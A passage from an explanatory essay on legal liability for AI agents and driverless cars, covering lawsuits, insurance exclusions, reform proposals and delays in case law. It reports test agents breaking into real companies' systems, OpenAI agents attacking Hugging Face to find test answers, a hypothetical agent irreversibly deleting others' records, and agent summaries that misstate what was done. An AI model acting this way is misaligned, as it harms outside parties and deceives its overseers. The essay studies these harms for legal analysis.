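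Amazon began blocking Muse at about the same time. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the message shown to Muse's users, which warned that an unauthorised agent "violates Amazon's Conditions of Use, to which our customers have agreed". Amazon is unlikely to sue its own shoppers. But if a shopper's agent did real damage inside another company's system, that company's obvious first basis for a claim would be its contract with the shopper.

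### Break-ins during cybersecurity tests

In 2026 several AI companies discovered that agents under test had entered the systems of real businesses. Anthropic disclosed four such incidents between 30 July and 9 September. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* explains that the company had told its models they were working in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Meta and Google confirmed break-ins by their own models, according to CNN in August and *The Indian Express* in September. The businesses had no part in the tests and had not agreed to any AI company's terms.

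No lawsuit or settlement over the Anthropic, Meta or Google incidents appears to be public, and no regulator appears to have penalised the companies for them. The affected businesses may have lost too little to justify suing, or the companies may have paid them privately, as robotaxi companies often do.

Official action did follow a larger break-in by OpenAI's agents. In July, about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, for roughly two and a half days, according to a complaint that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed on 16 November. Hugging Face found that the agents had reached five customer datasets and concluded that they were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. A group of states had already demanded answers from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania attorney general's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency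 From OpenAI*.

Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices and created a public nuisance. His office says OpenAI admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times in tests but disclosed only 27 of these incidents (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). The complaint also accuses the company of obstructing the investigation (Smalley, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, 2026). OpenAI has responded that the suit appears to single it out (Stanciuc, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*, 2026), and no court has tested the allegations.

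The state wants court orders to change OpenAI's practices, the return of improperly obtained money, the surrender of profits, and a penalty of up to $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. It is not asking for compensation for Hugging Face. If a judge counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the penalties could reach $400,000. Counting each person OpenAI had misled as a violation could produce a far larger sum.

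Hugging Face could bring its own claim, but it does not appear to have done so. OpenAI ran the agents itself, so it could not blame a user, as Perplexity did. A claim under the federal anti-hacking law would still be difficult, because the law requires intentional access and OpenAI would say that it never meant its agents to leave the test. Negligence fits better. AB 316 would stop OpenAI from blaming the agents' autonomy, but OpenAI could still dispute whether the attack was foreseeable. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) quotes Bonta's allegation that it was "entirely foreseeable". But Hugging Face's losses would probably consist of staff time and lost business, which negligence law often does not compensate.

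### Insurers draw back

Nobody has to carry liability insurance for an AI agent, as motorists must for a car. Businesses that use agents can also rely less on their general liability policies to cover claims by outsiders. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, gave them optional exclusions for generative AI from January 2026. One version removes cover for injury, property damage and wrongs such as defamation when they arise from generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted an "absolute" AI exclusion for policies covering company directors and professional errors.

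Other insurers sell the missing cover separately. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018, and its subsidiary HSB now offers AI liability insurance for small businesses. In 2025 the start-up Armilla and several Lloyd's insurers introduced a policy for losses from faulty AI tools. It pays when a tool performs worse than Armilla measured at the outset, so it may not cover a poor result within the expected error rate.

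In terms of Smith's distinction between exposure and uncertainty, insurers' retreat suggests that they don't trust their estimates, but it is not strong evidence that the losses will be large. They have no claims history for agents comparable to Swiss Re's for human drivers, and a fault in one popular model could produce thousands of claims in the same week. In 2014, insurers' standard wording also excluded data breaches from general policies, and businesses came to buy separate cyber insurance instead.

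A victim who wins a judgment against a small firm will collect little if the firm has no money and its insurance policy excludes claims involving AI.

### One deletion under three proposals

Suppose a bicycle shop in Sacramento pays a start-up $100 a month for an AI purchasing agent. The owner tells it to clear old orders from the shop's account with a wheel supplier. The supplier has mistakenly given the shop's login access to every customer's records, and the agent deletes all orders more than a month old, including 4,000 placed by other shops. The supplier spends $60,000 restoring them and dealing with missed deliveries.

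Under existing law, the supplier's best claim is probably in contract. The terms of its ordering system are likely to forbid customers from altering other people's data, and the shop is responsible for what its agent does. A negligence claim against the start-up is harder. AB 316 rules out the argument that the agent acted alone, and the supplier could say that any careful developer would make an agent ask before deleting thousands of records. The start-up would reply that the loss is purely financial. Either defendant could point to the supplier's own mistake with the login.

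Yao would assign tort liability according to how the user and the agent were working together when the harm occurred. The court would use the agent's log to decide whether the deletion served the user's goal. Here it did, because the owner wanted old orders cleared and the agent chose how to do it. Yao compares this to hiring an independent contractor, whose customer is generally not liable for the contractor's methods. The start-up would be liable instead, because it let the agent take an irreversible step that affected others without asking for confirmation. If the owner had only asked for a price comparison, the deletion would not have served her goal. Yao likens that to an employee who abandons work for a private errand, and would hold the developer strictly liable for a defective design. An owner who had knowingly switched off clear, specific warnings would share liability.

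This approach gives developers a good reason to add a confirmation step, which is easy to add. But the supplier would have to sue in tort a start-up it has never dealt with instead of a customer it knows, and the objection about purely financial loss remains. The supplier also needs the log, which the start-up probably controls. Yao responds that courts should hold a missing log against whoever was responsible for keeping it.

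Another proposal would make users liable for their agents as employers are liable for their staff. The legal scholar Anat Lior argued for a version of this in 2020. The supplier would have to show only that the agent was careless, not that the shop's owner was. A court might compare the agent with a human clerk, who would have noticed other shops' names on the orders. This is much like judging a robotaxi as a driver, and it would cost little to prove. But the shop would bear the loss, and it may have no insurance for it. If the start-up's licence limits claims to a year's fees, the shop could recover only $1,200 of the $60,000.

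Blycha and colleagues want every agent registered to one or more identified legal persons. Each agent would also carry machine-readable contract terms, and software would check each act against them before allowing it. In Sacramento, a term limiting the agent to the shop's own records could have prevented the deletion. Registration would have added little there, because the supplier already knew whose login it was. It would help far more against an unknown operator, such as the one behind the attack on the software maintainer.

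Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that their registry would not determine how much the registered person owes and would work only for agents that take part. Their warning of "broad economic instability" without such infrastructure deserves some caution because they are proposing their own system. Websites could also use identification to turn agents away, as Amazon wanted to do with Comet.

| Approach | Who would probably pay the supplier | What remains difficult |
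|---|---|---|
| Existing law | The shop, under its contract | The negligence claim against the start-up |
| Liability by type of interaction | The start-up | The log, and the bar on purely financial loss |
| User liable like an employer | The shop | Whether it has money or insurance |
| Registry | Whoever the ordinary rules make liable | Unregistered agents |

### The case that existing law is enough

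Many lawyers would say that the supplier needs none of these proposals because it has a contract, and that victims without one can rely on negligence, much as the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce argued. Courts in *Quoine*, *Moffatt* and *Mobley* applied existing law to software. Even Yao argues that the law already has the concepts it needs, and that agents' logs would let courts apply them.

The speed of *Amazon v. Perplexity* also supports this view. The Ninth Circuit ruled nine months after Amazon sued and about 13 months after Comet's release. But a party can appeal an injunction immediately, whereas a damages case normally can't be appealed until final judgment. Both companies could also afford to fight, and neither settled. Someone with a $60,000 loss is unlikely to get an appeal ruling that quickly.

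The defenders of existing law are probably right that agents do not require a new theory of responsibility. In the supplier's case, a ruling on whether deleted records count as damaged property would help more than deciding whether an agent is more like a contractor or an employee. The withdrawn EU directive dealt with proof and would not have settled the property question. A Californian lawyer can now tell the supplier to begin with the shop's contract. If one of the other shops lost a week's trade because its wheels never arrived, the lawyer could cite the supplier's promise to deliver, but could not say with confidence whether the start-up owes that shop anything.

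## The delays compared and what explains them

No higher court has ruled on the point, so the Californian lawyer cannot advise the shop that lost a week's trade. The same gap exists in nearly all the earlier cases. The table below compares their delays in years, up to 5 December 2026. A plus sign marks a minimum, usually because the delay is still running. A dash means no law made for the technology exists.

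| Technology and place | Deployed | First liability statute | First verdict or judgment | First binding ruling | Statute delay | Application delay | Claim delay | Precedent delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving cars, Britain | Not yet | April 2021 | None yet | None yet | −5.6, and the lead is growing | 8.4+ | None yet | Not started |
| Level 3 cars, Germany | May 2022 | 1909, adapted June 2017 | None known | None known | −113 or −4.9 | 4.9 | None known | 4.5+ |
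| Tesla Autopilot, US | October 2015 | None yet | April 2023 | None yet on who pays | 11+ | – | 3.5 to 7.6+ | 11+ |
| Driverless cars, California | October 2018 | None yet | None yet | None yet | 8+ | – | 0.6 to 1.8+ | 8+ |
| Software as a product, EU | Before 1985 | 9 December 2026 | None yet | None yet | 41+ | 2.1 | None yet | 41+ |
| Software as a product, US | Before 1991 | None yet | None known | None yet | 35+ | – | Not measured | 35+ |
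| Chatbot apps, US | November 2022 | None yet | None yet | None yet | 4+ | – | 1.9 | 4+ |
| Trading programs, Singapore | June 2016 | None on mistaken trades | 2019 | February 2020 | 10+ | – | 2.8+ | 3.7 |
| Airline chatbot, British Columbia | By November 2022 | None yet | February 2024 | None yet | 4+ | – | 1.3 | 4+ |
| Hiring software, US | By September 2020 | 1967 | None yet | None yet | −53 | – | 6+ | 6+ |
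| AI agents, US | January 2025 | None yet | None yet | None yet on harm | 1.8+ | – | None yet | 1.8+ |

Singapore is the only place in the table where a higher court has settled the question. Four rows have a statute that assigns liability, and in three of those the law took effect before the machine was in use. California's act on contracts made by computer is not in the table because it determines whether a contract exists, not who pays for harm.

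### What the table leaves out

The table's eleven rows are too few for statistics, and they are not a random sample because they include only disputes that somebody reported. Machines whose first accidents caused no dispute are missing, so the table probably makes the law look slower than it is. Unpublicized settlements have the same effect on the claim column, since they are often quick. The table also omits the dozens of pending Autopilot cases that Electrek mentioned in February 2026. But people who gave up or never found a lawyer are missing too, and including them would make the law look worse.

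Several start dates are open to dispute, and the choice changes the delay by nearly two years for AI agents and by decades for software in the EU. Choosing a different date can therefore usually make the law look fast or slow.

Someone may also be liable where the entry is "None yet". Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work* points out that liability exists by default unless a statute removes it, and that no American statute protects software in general. Apple, for example, paid hundreds of millions of dollars in settlements and fines over alleged problems with iPhone battery-management software. The airline chatbot's row is nearly empty too, although the law on that dispute was clear.

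### Why some delays are longer than others

Britain and Germany combine compulsory insurance with a rule that makes someone pay without proof of fault, and they give an injured pedestrian the clearest answer about who pays. Old evidence suggests that much of the benefit to victims comes from the insurance. Gifford (2018), in *Technological Triggers to Tort Revolutions*, describes a committee's study of American car accidents in 1932. The same negligence law applied whether or not the car was insured, but among victims with permanent disabilities, 4% received nothing when it was insured, compared with 79% when it was not.

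But insurance and strict liability only settle who pays first, and leave the later claim against the carmaker about as uncertain as it is in America. Britain and Germany may also have legislated about cars more quickly for other reasons, and two rows are too few to rule that out.

Settlement accounts for many of the gaps in the precedent column. In the Mendoza case, Carscoops notes, the judge had called the name "Autopilot" "plausibly misleading", but the settlement prevented a jury from hearing Elon Musk's statements about the system and ruled out a possible appeal. Settlement cannot explain why legislatures have done nothing. Most injury claims have always ended in settlement, and this holds the law back only while nobody knows what a fair settlement is.

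In contested cases, the speed of a decision seems to depend most on who controls the evidence. The claimants in *Moffatt* and *Quoine* already had the records and got decisions fairly quickly, unlike the Key Largo plaintiffs and Workday's accusers, whose opponents held them. This pattern comes from four cases, and it isn't limited to software. Part of the delay in the Autopilot cases is the ordinary delay of suing a carmaker. In another Florida case, a family suing Tesla over the death of a 19-year-old daughter asked for case-ending sanctions because, it says, the company repeatedly refused to hand over records of impact tests on the underside of its cars (Law360's *Tesla Faces Case-Ending Sanctions In Fla. Fatal Crash Suit*).

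A precedent also needs an injury worth suing over and then an appeal. Graham (2012), in *Of Frightened Horses and Autonomous Vehicles*, observes that lawsuits over an innovation may be rare for a long time when injured people and their lawyers don't know whether they have a claim. *Amazon v. Perplexity* was an exception, because two rich companies were fighting over an injunction.

Legislative deadlock explains why the American statute column is empty, and the history of factory accidents suggests when such deadlock breaks. Between 1911 and 1921, 43 states adopted workers' compensation. Gifford argues that workers and employers both wanted to escape the old law. Workers rarely won their lawsuits, partly because the "fellow-servant rule" stopped them from suing an employer over a colleague's carelessness. Employers expected that rule to collapse and feared what juries would then award. The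 new statutes guaranteed payment to workers and limited how much employers owed.

No-fault car insurance had a similar logic but less support. More than two dozen states had adopted some form of it by 1976, but none has done so since, and several have repealed their schemes. Insurance under these schemes cost more than supporters had promised, and Gifford expects lawyers for accident victims to resist anything similar for automated vehicles. In Congress today, carmakers want fewer claims and opponents of their bills want more rules, but neither side yet fears the present law enough to make a deal.

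Laws that exempt older products add a further delay. In Europe, the 1985 rules can still apply to some goods until 2036. American courts have no such cut-off date, but they reach a similar result when they judge a design by what was possible at the time of sale. Exempting older products is reasonable because a maker could not have priced in a duty that did not exist when it sold the product. But the exemption disadvantages owners of long-lived products that change through updates.

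No single explanation covers every row. A precedent requires an injury and an appeal, which probably explains most of the missing precedents. When a promising case ends without setting one, the usual reason is settlement. The need for an injury and an appeal cannot explain the missing statutes, because passing a statute depends on whether the people with influence over legislators would gain from the change.

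### How long steam and the car took

Gifford argues more broadly that waves of technology explain the most important changes in American tort law. He writes that strict liability was the prevailing standard before the railways, though few people sued. Locomotives and factory machines caused much worse injuries than horses and hand tools had, and large companies with insurance were worth suing. Courts responded by requiring proof of negligence, which by the late nineteenth century left many victims without compensation.

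Historians disagree about why. Morton Horwitz and Lawrence Friedman thought the change shifted the cost of industry onto workers and other victims. G. Edward White stressed new ideas about individual freedom. Gifford replies that industrialisation partly produced these ideas. He thinks judges mainly weighed the growing costs facing the railways against the railways' usefulness.

The car is the closer comparison, and its timeline is well documented. The dates below come from Gifford and from Pearl's *Hands Off the Wheel* (2020), a history of how Americans gave up the horse. Pearl dates the car's arrival in the United States to 1895.

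| Event | Years after 1895 |
|---|---|
| Connecticut passes the first state motor vehicle law, 1901 | 6 |
| Motor vehicles outnumber horse-drawn carriages in New York, 1912 | 17 |
| *MacPherson v. Buick* makes carmakers answerable to users for negligence, 1916 | 21 |
| 27% of registered cars have liability insurance, 1929 | 34 |
| A majority of states have laws that press owners to insure or prove they can pay, 1935 | 40 |

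Before *MacPherson*, someone hurt by a badly made car could usually sue only the business that had sold it to them, under a rule dating from an 1842 English stagecoach case. Judge Benjamin Cardozo of New York's highest court held that a maker owes users a duty of care when carelessness would put life and limb in danger. He wrote that precedents from the days of the stagecoach "do not fit the conditions of travel today". The ruling bound only New York, but other states followed it over the next decades. *MacPherson*'s precedent delay was 21 years, nearly twice Autopilot's so far.

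In *The Coming Connected-Products Liability Revolution*, Peck draws the opposite conclusion from the same history, arguing that tort law changes faster than any other area of law when technology creates new wrongs, and names railways and cars as examples. Tort law may change faster than other areas of law, but it still changed too slowly to help a driver injured in 1910.

Pearl argues that legal scholars overestimate the role of law when technologies change. Cost, convenience and taste did far more than statutes or lawsuits to replace the horse, and she expects insurance markets and consumers to solve many of the problems lawyers foresee with driverless cars. She is persuasive on adoption, and the British and American experience since 2018 fits her view. But a technology can spread quickly while the people it injures go uncompensated. By 1929 half of American households had a car, and nearly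 three-quarters of cars had no liability insurance.

American law adapted to ordinary crashes mostly through the way insurers settled claims. Gifford describes a 1970 study by H. Laurence Ross, which found that adjusters rarely argued about negligence as a court would. They asked whether someone had broken a traffic rule, paid something to most claimants who could prove a financial loss, and often set the payment at about three times the medical bills. Although negligence was still the formal rule, in practice the system worked more like workers' compensation, with costs low enough for small claims.

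Robotaxi claims could develop the same way, and California's new police notices may give adjusters the traffic violation they need. But adjusters worked out their formula after handling huge numbers of similar crashes, and the driverless fleets have not produced enough injury claims to serve as a basis for bargaining.

### Odd first cases and borrowed comparisons

Graham looked at the first lawsuits over cars, aeroplanes, radio, television and Tasers. He found that the earliest cases may be unlike later ones, yet the rules they produce persist. One early example is *Nason v. West* (1900), in which the owners of a horse frightened by a carefully driven steam carriage sued, a kind of dispute that disappeared as cars replaced horses. The New York court sensibly declined to call the machine a nuisance merely because horses were not yet used to it, according to an opinion quoted by Alexi.

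Software fits this pattern well. American lawyers still cite a 1991 ruling on a mushroom guide when they argue about apps. Singapore's judges traced their rule on trading programs back to a case about a car park's ticket machine. *Garcia*, the best-known decision on a chatbot as a product, came from the death of a child who talked to invented characters, a very different situation from a program giving a wrong dose or deleting a file. If *Amazon v. Perplexity* becomes the leading case on agents, courts will have begun with an agent that did what its users asked.

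Graham also warns that courts compare new machines with old ones because they are similar in form, and that these comparisons become less apt over time. *Putting the Reins on Autonomous Vehicle Liability* lists comparisons that writers have proposed for driverless cars, including elevators, aircraft autopilots and human beings, but prefers the horse, because a horse also perceives and interprets its surroundings. The choice matters to victims because comparing a robotaxi to a human driver makes a bad left turn the issue, while comparing it to an elevator invites a dispute about engineering.

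Early adopters may also have more trouble recovering damages than later users. The Tesla verdicts are consistent with this, since the owners who went to trial in California lost and the bystanders in Florida won. The verdicts are only weak support, because the Florida plaintiffs also had a better legal theory and better evidence.

Gifford tries to predict how the law will change based on four features of a new technology: how often it injures people, how badly, how hard claims are to prove, and how useful it is. He expected automated vehicles to be very useful and to have far fewer accidents, but with worse injuries in those that remained and claims that were hard to prove. He concluded that some form of compensation without proof of fault was likely. Waymo's record supports him on accident frequency. But no American legislature has adopted such a scheme for driverless cars, and his sources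 wrongly forecast that consumers would widely have them by 2021.

A deeper difficulty with the model, which Gifford largely concedes, is that more injuries, or worse ones, can lead lawmakers either to help victims or to protect the industry that has to pay them. Railway accidents led lawmakers to protect the industry, while factory accidents led them to help victims. A model that allows for both outcomes can organise past changes in the law, but it gives little help in predicting the direction of the next change and none in predicting its date.

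### What a long wait means for AI agents

Cars took more than three decades to reach half of American households, so courts had time to make mistakes while there were still fairly few victims. Agents are spreading faster, so their use can grow more between an injury and the ruling on it. If use doubles every *d* years and the ruling comes *L* years after the injury, use grows by a factor of 2^(L/d) in between. With use doubling every year, that factor is 64 for a ruling that takes six years but only 4 for one that takes two.

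On the same assumptions, 63 of every 64 tasks agents had done by the day of the ruling would have come after the injury. Nearly everyone an agent harmed between the injury and the ruling would have had to settle, sue or give up without knowing the rule.

These figures are an illustration, not a forecast. Six years is realistic for a contested case, since the Key Largo plaintiffs waited slightly longer for a verdict alone, but the yearly doubling is invented. Some measures of use could not double every year for six years. For example, 64 times as many accounts as Meta's agent Muse had in October 2026 would exceed the combined population of the United States and Canada. The number of tasks per account could keep growing for longer. Losses might also grow more slowly than use. If harmful mistakes per task halved each year, yearly losses would not grow at all.

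AI models also change faster than courts decide cases. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, GPT-5.1 in November and GPT-5.2 in December. Even at one release every six months, 12 new versions would appear during a six-year case. A finding that one version had a defective design would then be of little help in judging the version in use. A ruling on a more general point would stay useful for longer, for example that a business must honour what its agent promises, or that deleted records count as damaged property.

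Car victims had help that people harmed by software agents mostly lack. Police often write a report on a serious crash, the number plate can be traced to an owner, and compulsory insurance means there is usually money to collect. Every court also recognises a broken leg as harm. Someone harmed by an agent may not know that an agent was involved, let alone whose it was. There may be no insurance, and the loss is usually only financial.

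Gifford's model suggests that no-fault schemes work best for claims that are hard to prove and too small to justify the expense, as many claims for losses caused by software agents are. But the model covers personal injuries, and the schemes he studied arose when injured people were numerous and organised. Workers had unions, for example, whereas customers whose bookings an agent has muddled do not know one another.

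Liability claims involving agents have two advantages over those involving early cars. An agent's logs can record each instruction and step, which is better evidence than the account of a witness who glimpsed a crash, if the developer keeps the logs and has to disclose them. The agent's own summary can't replace the logs, as the experiment with OpenClaw agents showed. Many agents also work among parties who already have contracts, and contract disputes have been the quickest to resolve.

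But neither advantage is available to everyone. In the Sacramento example, the other shop whose wheels never arrived has no contract with the agent's developer, and the log is on the developer's computers.
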